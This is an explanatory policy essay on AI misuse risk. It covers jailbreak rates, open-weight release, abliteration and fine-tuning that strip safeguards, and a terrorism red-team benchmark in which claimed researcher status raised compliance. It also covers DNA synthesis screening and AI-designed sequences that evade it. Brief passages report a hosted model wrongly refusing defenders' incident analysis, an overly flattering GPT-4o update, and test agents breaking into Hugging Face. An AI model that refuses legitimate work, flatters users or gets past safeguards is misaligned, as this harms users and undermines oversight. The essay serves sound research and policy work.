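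Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent. For most threats, they thought there was too little research to say how much risk open models added. Their worry about images has held up. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Kapoor and colleagues made their judgement about software flaws when models were less capable. The best models completed just over 10% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and half by late 2025.

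The US government took a similar position in July 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence and be ready to act on it.

Jailbreaks matter to this framework because they change the baseline for judging an open release. If criminals can already get dangerous help by jailbreaking a closed model, an equally capable open one gives them little they lack. Plenty of evidence supports the premise. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update from a panel chaired by Yoshua Bengio, estimated that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts.

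How much more a closed model protects than an open one depends on what a jailbreak costs. If attackers take the cheapest route to the help they want, an open release benefits only those who couldn't afford the cheapest existing route but can afford to use the open model. Outside biology, FAR.AI could jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro so cheaply that an open-weight model no more capable than those two would have given few new people access to dangerous help. Claude Fable 5 withstood the same attacks, so an open version of it would have given many more people access. The argument for openness is therefore fairly good when the closed alternative is badly defended, but poor for a model that is both the most capable and the best defended.

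Marginal comparisons, like severity scores for jailbreaks, also depend on a baseline that changes over time. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained them to perform malicious tasks and concluded that they were no more dangerous than models already available. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel call this approach sensible on its face but note that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba had released open models of similar capability without publishing comparable tests. If ten successive releases each add 10% to what attackers can already do, each increase looks minor, but together they multiply attackers' capability by about 2.6.

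### What a closed developer can still do after a jailbreak

Models that can all be jailbroken may still differ in how long that takes and in whether anyone notices. In AISI's tests, open-weight models were jailbroken about as fast as poorly defended closed models but far faster than well-defended ones, so the claim that closed models protect little more than open ones is true only of some closed models.

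Time to a first jailbreak is only part of the difference between closed and open models. The developer of a closed model can also patch the jailbreak, ban the people who used it or withdraw the model. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but existing copies would still work and their owners could pass them on.

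A closed developer can lose much of this advantage by letting customers fine-tune its models, which means training them further on the customers' own data. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning could undo the safeguards on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped the attacks they tried.

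The Chinese company Moonshot AI provided a good test of the argument in July 2026, when it ran its Kimi K3 model on its own servers for eleven days before publishing the weights. According to Adam Hadley's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart CAISI examined the hosted version and found that its guardrails did not stop it from attempting to write exploits. Publishing K3 therefore removed very little existing protection, but it also removed the chance to add more later. That might have mattered more, since K3 could still do harm. It reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

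### Safeguards that obstruct defenders

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argues in his July 2026 column *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that closed models' safeguards can leave the public less safe. OpenAI agents under test had just broken into Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse records of the attack with a commercially hosted model, which refused on safety grounds. They instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines, so they didn't have to send the stolen credentials or other sensitive data to another company.

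Ng accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests and requests for instructions on hurting people. Beyond that, he would put more effort into responsible use than into making the model itself safe, because a model, like a hammer, can only be made so safe. He also thinks some closed developers exaggerate the dangers of open models to get their competitors regulated. He quotes David Sacks, who had defended the restriction of Fable 5 a month earlier, making the marginal-risk argument that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones will do anyway.

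The Hugging Face case illustrates a real drawback of closed models, and it fits AISI's finding well. An attacker whose request is refused can spend hours looking for a jailbreak, but a defender responding to an incident doesn't have that time and usually won't break the terms of service. The same safeguards may therefore delay the defender more than the attacker.

It doesn't follow that the safeguards do nothing against attackers, and Ng doesn't claim that it does. Vetted access would answer much of his complaint if defenders had arranged it before they needed it, but Hugging Face's experience suggests that in July 2026 even a prominent technology company might not have done so. We also can't judge from one incident how often open models help attackers, who leave fewer records of their success. Ng may be right to suspect closed developers' motives, since they stand to gain from restrictions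 on open developers, but those motives don't affect whether someone can strip the safeguards from a published model.

The other benefits of openness are probably larger, though less dramatic. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* mentions privacy, lower cost and a model that its supplier can't change or shut down. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Closed developers can give outside researchers some access, but they choose who gets it and can withdraw it.

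### Tech Against Terrorism's comparison

In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, published a test of both open and closed models. It sent each model 627 requests, covering just over 200 things that someone planning an attack might want. Each thing was requested in three ways, by a user who claimed to be a terrorist, to be running a covert operation or to be a safety researcher. The organisation tested 162 models and ranked 134, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*.

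The standard for passing was strict. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* explains that a model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 for refusing consistently, with more serious subjects counting for more. A model could refuse 626 requests, answer one, and fail. Of the 134 models, 81 failed. The National reports that another 51 gave some useful advice, which left two provisional passes, both for Anthropic models.

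CBS News says that open-weight and closed models scored similarly. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, which draws on Wired's account, says closed models did better on average. Both reports can be true if the gap was small. Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, had found a similar pattern in a July pilot of 27 models and wrote that "open against closed is not the fault line". Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, were both among the safest in the pilot. The pilot included only four closed models, so it was weak evidence about closed models as a group.

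All 13 altered copies of open-weight models failed the October test. Someone had changed their weights to remove the tendency to refuse, a process called "abliteration". Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 as released and about 3 after abliteration.

The similar scores for open and closed models don't support the view that closing a model achieves little, because the test measured how models respond to plain requests. Hadley's pilot used no jailbreaks and allowed no second attempt after a refusal, and the October requests seem to have been equally plain. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether a developer would notice a customer who kept asking, or how long a jailbreak would keep working. An attacker can also use an open model in whatever form they prefer, which is the version that scored 3 rather than the one that scored 97. The fair comparison is between that version and a closed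 model as its developer runs it.

Altered copies of open models also appear quickly. ENTER.CO reports that in 2024 the first one appeared an average of more than 24 days after a new model's release, and that the average is now under three days. In late September, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards.

One result counts against both open and closed models. Models gave usable answers to self-declared terrorists just under 2% of the time, and to self-declared safety researchers 16.9% of the time. Refusal training evidently relies a good deal on what users claim about themselves. The developer of a closed model could at least check these claims by asking customers to prove who they are and where they work, whereas the developer of an open model never deals with the user directly.

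The test has limits that its makers acknowledge. It measures whether a model provides what someone asked for, but not whether a person could act on it. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and the fact that it answered doesn't show that its answers were right. Hadley adds that altering a model can damage its performance and that the effects on the largest models are uncertain. Thirteen copies are also a small sample, though it isn't surprising that all of them complied, since people had altered them to do so.

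There is less evidence of actual use. According to CBS News, the report found no sign that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models, apart from one chatbot that a self-described Nazi had built from an altered copy and was selling. Yet the organisation's tracker lists more than 30 plots or attacks in which people got practical help from an AI tool. The report's finding may refer only to altered models. If so, the known cases mostly involve ordinary products, and altered models are so far a potential danger. Their use would also be the hardest to detect, since no company keeps a record of it.

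### Restricting open release instead

If safeguards are unreliable, one may also conclude that the most capable models should never be published. Nobody can repair or recall an open model, so on this view its developer should judge it before release as though it had no safeguards.

Murphy and colleagues want developers to test a model's "evil twin", a version with the same abilities and no refusals, and to agree on a threshold of acceptable risk before anyone crosses it. They would also apply the test to closed models that customers can fine-tune, which makes their position more consistent than a simple preference for closed release. Petropoulos and colleagues propose stricter requirements for more capable models, and some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. But any one of those users could leak the weights, and the release would then be as open as any other.

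Hadley says he is not arguing against publishing weights, and he calls open models among the most valuable developments in the field. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) also denies wanting a ban. But Hadley thinks "a controlled release or none" may be right where a model is highly capable and its guardrails prove removable. He also believes guardrails can probably be removed from every open-weight model, so in practice the condition comes down to capability, and his proposal is closer to a restriction on the best open models than it sounds.

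The October report also recommends that developers not release a model that fails a common test. Under the report's own pass mark, three in five of the ranked models, including closed ones, would not have been released, many of them because of answers that might not have helped anyone. A more practical recommendation is that hosting sites keep failed copies out of search results and check the identity of people who download them. This wouldn't stop someone who already has a copy, but it would make altered models harder for an impulsive teenager to come across, and Hadley worries more about young people radicalising themselves than about established groups.

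Yacine Jernite, who heads work on machine learning and society at Hugging Face, welcomed the benchmark as one signal among many. But he told CBS News that some of the recommendations were incompatible with open research and might make the wider ecosystem less safe. He also objected to treating "abliterated" as a synonym for "harmful", since a model that refuses to discuss an attack is useless to people investigating it. That is a fair point about any single altered model, but it is less persuasive when the model will also explain how to make explosives, which a security team doesn't need.

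National restrictions on open-weight models, like national rules on safeguards, would not cover most of the leading ones, which come from China. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed models, so an American or British rule would keep a given ability out of open-weight models for only about that long unless China adopted a similar rule. It would also leave users who want open weights with Chinese models. A restriction makes most sense when a model is far more capable than anything people can already download and the leading countries agree to the restriction.

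Some people expect closed models to make restrictions on open models unnecessary. The essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (February 2026) quotes an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. He thought that by the time an open model was dangerous enough to help terrorists build a biological weapon, far more powerful closed systems would probably detect them, though he said he was not confident. The essay replies that this would take surveillance on a scale no government has arranged and few people would welcome. Its writer accepts that all models can be jailbroken but still doesn't support regulating open models today, because they are one of the few checks on the companies that control the most advanced AI. People who accept that premise can evidently favor quite different policies, depending on how much they fear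 concentrated power.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Much of this dispute rests on the assumption that a published model contains dangerous knowledge behind a removable barrier. Refusal training does leave that knowledge in place, so removing the refusals makes it available again. Developers could instead leave the dangerous material out of the training data. Removing the refusals would then produce a model that complies with dangerous requests but lacks the knowledge to fulfil them. Anyone who wanted to add that knowledge would have to train the model further, which takes suitable material, computing power and some expertise.

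The best-known demonstration is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool.

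Other attempts have gone less well. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI cited gpt-oss as an example of the method, but Casper and colleagues report in a March 2026 review that Wallace and colleagues found its filtering ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much they removed or what they spent on it, so it is hard to tell why one attempt worked and another didn't. The review suggests, roughly, that filtering out the material of a whole scientific field seems to produce lasting ignorance, but filtering for a narrow speciality, or for a tendency such as rudeness, does not. A plausible reason is that a model can pick up a tendency or a few specialised facts from little text, but needs a great deal to learn a field.

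Removing a whole field from the training data also removes a lot of harmless material. Suppose a collection has a billion documents, of which one in 10,000 is dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous documents and wrongly removes 1% of the others would delete 99,000 dangerous documents and about ten million harmless ones, leaving 1,000 dangerous ones. A stricter filter would catch some of those but lose more biology that a medical researcher wants the model to know. The computing power needed to run the filter is a smaller problem. O'Brien and colleagues' version used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training, though it too discarded many harmless documents.

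Nobody yet knows how well filtering dangerous documents out of training data works for the largest models. They may learn more from the documents that slip through, or infer the missing information from harmless ones. In December 2025, AISI described the evidence as early and the method's precision as unclear. Filtering looks least promising for cybersecurity, because models learn to attack and repair software from much the same material. Removing all of it would leave a model of little use for programming.

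Developers have also tried to train models so that their safeguards survive tampering. Hadley cites May 2026 research by Kuo, Yadav and Smith, who found such defences "susceptible to simple attacks". Casper and colleagues think that anyone with enough data and further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make that laborious. Filtering has the same aim. It has produced the best results so far among defences that can be released with the weights, but those results cover only biology, fairly small models and attackers with limited means.

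Developers of closed models can also filter their training data, which would help because a jailbreak can't extract what a model never learned. For biology, filtering could make both open and closed models safer and narrow the difference in risk between them. It would not affect the unfiltered models that people have already downloaded.

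## The case for stopping misuse at DNA synthesis

A check outside the model, unlike filtered training data, would apply to everyone, whether they had jailbroken a closed model, removed the refusals from an open one or used no AI at all. For biological weapons, the most widely supported check is on synthetic DNA, which scientists order from specialist companies or print on machines in their own laboratories. Supporters want every supplier to screen both the order and the customer before shipping.

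### Why a model can't judge how people will use its answers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general case for this approach in March 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that the same answer can be harmless or dangerous depending on how someone uses it, and that the model usually lacks that information. Their simplest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the recipient to open a document. The harmful part is the document, which the criminal never has to show the model. A model that refused to write any such email would also refuse many legitimate ones.

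Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of biology. In their view, information about pathogens is already on the internet, and the hard part for an attacker is obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work. Most of the questions an attacker would have during that work are about synthetic biology in general. To be certain that its model would never help an attacker, a developer would have to make it refuse to help with any bioengineering.

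The case for stopping misuse at DNA synthesis would hold even if developers fixed jailbreaks, which Narayanan and Kapoor think might eventually happen. They think misuse would continue through requests that there is no reason to block. AISI's finding is a separate reason to stop misuse at synthesis, because it shows that safeguards can also fail on plainly malicious requests.

One proposal is to put most defences at the places where attackers use a model's output. Against phishing, this would mean relying on the email scanners and lists of malicious websites that defenders have been improving for two decades. Red-teaming would continue, but since testers will always find that people can misuse a model, they would look instead for what it newly allows attackers to do. This would give defenders elsewhere time to prepare.

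Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures do belong in the model, and that which ones must be judged case by case. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept much of this. They make an exception for material such as sexual images of children, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also think a company that hosts a model can recognise misuse fairly well by reviewing hundreds of an account's queries together. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 gives each side some support. Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted the near-total block on biology at launch, but the company later loosened it, which showed that finer distinctions were possible.

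Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the best place for a defence depends on the harm. A good place is a step that attackers can't easily avoid and where their intent becomes visible.

### Why defenders favour synthetic DNA

A virus is a stretch of genetic code inside a protein shell, and the code can be short. The virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 bases, the letters of the genetic code, compared with 3 billion in the human genome. In 2002 researchers built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without a natural sample, for $300,000. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, puts the current cost of the equivalent material at less than $1,000. Its writers work at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects.

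With research partners, they assessed more than 200 other places where governments or companies might intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and judged none as promising as DNA. Nearly every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA, they argue, whereas restricting a particular laboratory animal would only push an attacker towards a pathogen that doesn't need it. A DNA order also reveals much more about intent than the purchase of a petri dish, because the supplier knows who the customer is and can tell a piece of smallpox from the gene for a fluorescent protein. Gene-length DNA is also hard to make accurately. Hobbyists can mix a bacterial growth medium from ordinary ingredients, but they have to buy genes from one of roughly 200 companies.

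A DNA company has to make each order separately and can refuse the next one, while a developer that releases an open-weight model loses control of every copy. This is a reason to intervene at DNA synthesis, even though the number of companies favors intervening at the model, since two hundred companies synthesize DNA and far fewer develop the most capable AI models.

The case for screening DNA orders is stronger for engineered pathogens than for natural ones. Someone who already has a live pathogen doesn't need to order its genome, and the IFP essay treats securing live pathogens as comparably important. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports a similar worry from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who told *Science* that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Screening is therefore most valuable for pathogens that are hard to obtain, such as smallpox,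 which no longer exists in nature. For the others, governments would also have to control the collections that store live pathogens and the laboratories that run experiments for paying customers.

### What happens to an order

A customer orders DNA by sending the supplier a sequence, the string of bases to assemble. Software compares it with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it matches, it is called a sequence of concern, and the supplier investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use. Staff may look up the customer's publications and employer and check sanctions lists. They then fill the order, hold it while they ask more questions, or refuse it. Gammack, who works at a company that sells DNA, describes these steps in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* and notes that they delay some orders and occasionally lose the company a sale.

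Suppliers need to check both the DNA sequence and the customer because dangerous orders are so rare. Suppose a supplier receives a million orders, one of them malicious, and its software catches that one but also flags 1% of the innocent ones. Staff then have about 10,000 flagged orders, only one of them malicious. If a quick check of the customer clears 99% of the innocent ones, about 100 remain for a closer look. Without the customer check, the supplier would have to delay thousands of scientists' orders or fill most of the flagged orders without further review.

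A supplier that refuses an order can also report it to the police, whereas after most refusals by an AI model, the user can usually rephrase the request. If suppliers keep records, investigators can return to an order that looked innocent when it arrived, and they can trace a suspicious sample to the company that made it. AI companies get a similar benefit from keeping old conversations. In its guidance, ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, recommends keeping records whenever a sequence of concern changes hands, including transfers from one customer to another.

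Comparing sequences is cheap, and free software can do it. Checking customers costs more because people have to do much of the work. The IFP essay cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210. If a supplier checked the customer again for every order, a human reviewer would cost 7% to 20% of the price, and an AI-assisted check would cost less than 2%.

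### The open letter of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, a large group of scientists, technology executives and former officials published a letter calling for American law to make DNA synthesis screening compulsory. Two think tanks, IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reprints it in full.

The signatories include the heads of four leading AI organisations: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* also names David Baker, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, and the cryptographer Martin Hellman. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

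The signatories want Congress to require suppliers of DNA and RNA, and makers of synthesis machines, to check requests for sequences of concern and verify customers. Suppliers would also have to record orders so investigators could trace a threat that got past the first check. They ask Congress to act in its current session and suggest that states base any rules on existing federal and industry guidelines to avoid conflicting laws.

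The letter doesn't mention jailbreaks. The signatories argue from AI's rising capability, citing systems that now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. They call the evidence about present danger "genuinely mixed" but expect attackers' lack of knowledge to hold them back less over time. They add that support for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI, because scientists and governments recognised the risk decades ago.

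The case for screening DNA orders doesn't depend on AISI's finding either. Screening would be worth having even if no model could be jailbroken, since people can get biological knowledge from textbooks and colleagues. The finding does make screening more valuable, because more people can get past a model's safeguards. But whether DNA synthesis is the right place for a check depends on how pathogens are made and sold, not on whether models can be jailbroken.

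### What governments required by late 2026

American suppliers began screening voluntarily. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that private developers wrote the first screening software for gene-synthesis companies in the mid-2000s, and that the federal government's first guidance, in 2010, was a voluntary best practice. By then several large suppliers had formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders and customers.

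In 2024 a White House framework first required scientists with federal funding for the life sciences to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders, but suppliers merely had to attest that they did. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* notes that his order also aimed to extend screening to research without federal money, which makes up an estimated 25% of the work on human pathogens in the United States.

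The replacement came on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy, known as NSTM-6, which takes full effect in October 2027. Suppliers that want federally funded customers must be certified and must use screening software verified by NIST, the federal standards institute. NIST will test both the software and the suppliers with simulated attacks. The software must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that moving from voluntary to verified screening is real progress.

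The policy still applies only to people who take federal research money, despite the aim of the 2025 order. The government says the policy should be carried out in a way that encourages screening of all DNA orders, but NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, finds no mechanism for doing this. NTI wants Congress to pass a law covering everyone else. The main proposal is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), which U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in January 2026.

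| | NSTM-6, the policy of November 2026 | S. 3741, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Recipients of federal life-science funding and the suppliers they buy from | Anyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States |
| How the government checks | NIST verifies the software and red-teams suppliers | Audits, with red-teaming at random intervals |
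| Records | At least eight years | No express requirement |
| Penalties | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility | Up to $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for a company |
| How it could change | A later administration can revise it | Only Congress can repeal it, but the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules |

The bill would close the largest gap in the policy, but it leaves out the record-keeping that the June letter's signatories asked for. The Commerce Department might be able to add it when it writes the rules. Cotton and Klobuchar describe screening as a stopgap while the government develops a fuller biosecurity strategy.

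By 12 November 2026 the bill was still in committee. A House bill on the same subject, introduced on 31 August, was also in committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, and NTI is already asking for a combined version early in that Congress. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes unusual agreement between the parties and support from industry, but counts gridlock in Congress among the main obstacles. The first bill has spent ten months in committee despite having hardly any open opponents, which suggests that Mehta and Hopkins are right about gridlock.

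Europe was also still preparing its rules. According to the IFP essay, the European Union's Biotech Act, a package that mostly loosens regulation, includes synthesis screening as a core security provision. The essay also notes that the UK named mandatory screening a priority in its 2025 biological security strategy, and that New Zealand has a bill. It reported in June 2026 that no such mandate was yet in operation.

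A study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimates that compulsory screening would bring Britain £3.50 in avoided harm for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year. These figures imply an annual cost of about £60 million. The estimated benefit must depend heavily on how likely one thinks an engineered pandemic is and how often screening would prevent it, and no one can measure either well.

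### Suppliers that don't screen

Like the safeguards on AI models, DNA synthesis screening can fail. The IFP essay describes how its writers had a short fragment of the Ebola virus's genome sent to their shared office in 2025, and the supplier asked no questions. It also cites a 2025 study in which many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Experts disputed that study's methods, but according to the essay, several unpublished tests, one of which its writers helped with, support the general conclusion. Some of the suppliers that failed had claimed to screen orders. Outsiders can't examine the unpublished tests, but there is a good reason to keep them private, because a list of the failures would help people trying to obtain dangerous sequences.

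Estimates of how many suppliers screen are rough. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 known suppliers worldwide and reports that only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. The count is larger than IFP's 200, which covers only companies that make gene-length DNA. The paper adds that in poorer countries, the usual reason for not screening is that governments haven't taken up the subject, and that few people actively oppose screening.

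People disagree about how much these gaps matter. Gammack thinks one supplier's failure can undermine everyone else's work, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* makes the same point about a single loosely regulated company. The IFP essay disagrees, arguing that incomplete screening can still deter people because a buyer who can't tell which suppliers screen risks a police investigation with every order. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had the transmitter.

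With the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande, they built a model of an attacker who may give up beforehand, pick a supplier that doesn't screen, get past one that does, or try again after a refusal. A simplified version shows why coverage matters. Let *c* be the share of suppliers that screen and *e* the share of dangerous orders that screening catches. An attacker who picks a supplier at random succeeds on the first attempt with probability *s* = 1 − *ce*. Let *d* be the chance that a refusal ends the attempt, either because the attacker gives up or because the police step in. The chance of eventual success is then *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*). The table uses invented values and assumes that screening catches 90% of dangerous orders (*e* = 0.9) and that a refusal has an even chance of ending the attempt (*d* = 0.5).

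| Share of suppliers that screen | Success on the first attempt | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 90% | 19% | 32% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

Going from 10% to 20% coverage lowers the chance of eventual success by only about 5 percentage points, while going from 80% to 90% lowers it by about 12. Casagrande's fuller model has a similar shape. Screening achieves almost nothing at low coverage, the benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50% or 60%, and the authors aim for 80%. Reporting also matters a great deal in the formula, because if refusals have no consequences and the attacker never gives up, *d* is zero and the attacker eventually succeeds at every coverage level in the table.

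All of this assumes that the attacker has to guess which suppliers screen. If attackers can easily find out which ones don't, coverage makes little difference until it is nearly complete. The LoJack comparison is also a bit generous. A professional car thief steals many cars and will sooner or later take one with a transmitter, whereas someone planning a single attack may need to be lucky only once. Casagrande's model is available only on request, so the 80% figure is best treated as an expert's target, as the authors describe it.

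The need for uncertainty about which suppliers screen also creates a problem for the new American policy. The IFP essay warns against publishing lists of suppliers that screen, but scientists with federal grants have to know which suppliers are certified, so the names can hardly stay secret. A law covering the whole market would avoid this problem because everyone would have to assume that any American supplier screens.

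Even a perfect American law would reach only part of the world's supply. The United States has about 25% of the companies that make gene-length DNA, the EU 11% and China 33%. If only the US and EU required screening, 36% of companies would be covered, well below the level at which Casagrande's model shows much benefit. Adding China would raise that to about 70%. ChinaTalk therefore recommends putting screening on the agenda of the AI talks between the US and China, and argues that neither side has much reason to object. This seems plausible, since leading Chinese suppliers already take part in the voluntary consortium.

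Trade can give a national rule some effect abroad. At least one German supplier bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. S. 3741 would apply to foreign companies that sell to people in the United States, but as written it wouldn't cover an American company that sold only abroad. NTI wants the final law to cover those sales.

Another gap is that each supplier sees only its own orders, and a sequence may not look dangerous until someone compares orders from several companies. S. 3741 would set up a shared system for comparing orders, designed to let suppliers submit information without exposing their customers' work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* that the November policy leaves some room for evasion here. Early work on an industry clearinghouse has started, but the IFP essay describes the problem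 as unsolved.

### Laboratory machines and sequences no one has listed

Benchtop synthesizers let a laboratory make DNA without placing an order. Today's machines are few and make fairly short pieces, but the IFP essay predicts that they will become more common and make longer ones. The remedy is to build screening into the machine. Under the November policy, new machines that federally funded laboratories buy must refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, and they can work offline only under conditions NIST has approved.

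Gronvall points out that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines still in use but doesn't require it. Every machine sold without screening in the meantime adds to the problem, which is a good argument for acting while there are few of them. Yet according to the IFP essay, nobody in the world is known to work full-time on securing these machines.

AI-designed sequences are harder to catch, because most screening checks whether a sequence resembles one already on a list. Researchers have used Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Some were different enough from anything in nature to count as new species. These viruses can't infect people, but they show that a sequence can work without closely resembling a known one.

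The best-known test of this weakness, led by Microsoft researchers, appeared in *Science* in 2025. According to the IFP essay's summary, AI tools from about 2023 could redesign proteins of concern so that screening software no longer recognised them. The software's makers have since updated it to catch such designs. A design that gets past the software may also be useless to an attacker, because harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way didn't reliably keep working in laboratory experiments. But the experiments covered only a few proteins, and design tools have improved since 2023.

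The proposed remedy is software that predicts what a sequence would do instead of checking what it looks like. The start-up Fourth Eon Bio is developing such a system with money from Sentinel Bio, so the essay's authors have a stake in the idea. They still advise against making it the first priority, because attackers don't need AI to disguise a sequence while some suppliers don't screen orders at all. That makes sense for now, but if governments get most suppliers to screen, attackers will have more reason to try disguised sequences.

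The Counterfactual's *AI Can Already Evade DNA Synthesis Screening* (2026) criticises S. 3741 for not addressing this kind of evasion. The criticism is partly right. The bill would have NIST work out when a new sequence should count as dangerous and build prototype models that predict a sequence's function, but it wouldn't require suppliers to use them. It would make the Commerce Department review the rules at least every two years, which would give officials a chance to add such a requirement once the technology works.

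NIST will have a lot of work no matter who writes the rules. The November policy requires it, subject to available funding, to set the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the suppliers. Endy doubts that the money will arrive in time.

### Who would bear the cost

AI companies have an obvious interest in putting the barrier somewhere other than their own models. ChinaTalk lists as an advantage of screening that it places most of the burden on DNA suppliers and little on AI developers. A sceptic could conclude that Altman, Amodei and the others signed the June letter to pass the problem to a smaller industry. The letter gives this view some support, because its signatories ask a good deal of DNA suppliers and make no promise in it about the safeguards on AI models.

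AI companies' conduct so far suggests that they don't intend to leave the problem to DNA suppliers. They defend their models most heavily in biology, and Anthropic accepted that Fable 5 would be nearly useless to biologists at launch. The companies could become less cautious once DNA screening is compulsory, because a developer under pressure from impatient customers could point to the screening as a reason to relax its own filters.

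Gammack writes that DNA suppliers are themselves asking for enforceable rules, and several of their leaders signed the letter. Suppliers that screen orders now pay to do so and lose business to those that don't, so a rule for everyone would help them compete. But Mehta and Hopkins list regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, among the risks. Large suppliers could favour checks that small ones can't afford, although free software and cheaper customer checks reduce this danger.

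Who should do the checking and who should pay for it are separate questions. The DNA supplier can check most cheaply because it is the only party that sees both the sequence and the customer. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences outside the model impose a great cost on the rest of society, and they think AI developers should bear some of it because they profit from the beneficial uses. They know of no legal way to make developers pay. A levy on AI developers to fund NIST's testing would be one way to do so, and the companies whose leaders signed the letter would find it awkward to oppose.

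## How much harm a jailbroken answer enables

Most of the proposals other than DNA screening depend on how much a jailbroken model helps an attacker. If its answers add little to what a person could find online, a jailbreak is a poor reason to fine a developer or take a model off the market. If they add a lot, the seven hours an AISI expert needed to jailbreak a well-defended model offer little protection, since others can copy the method.

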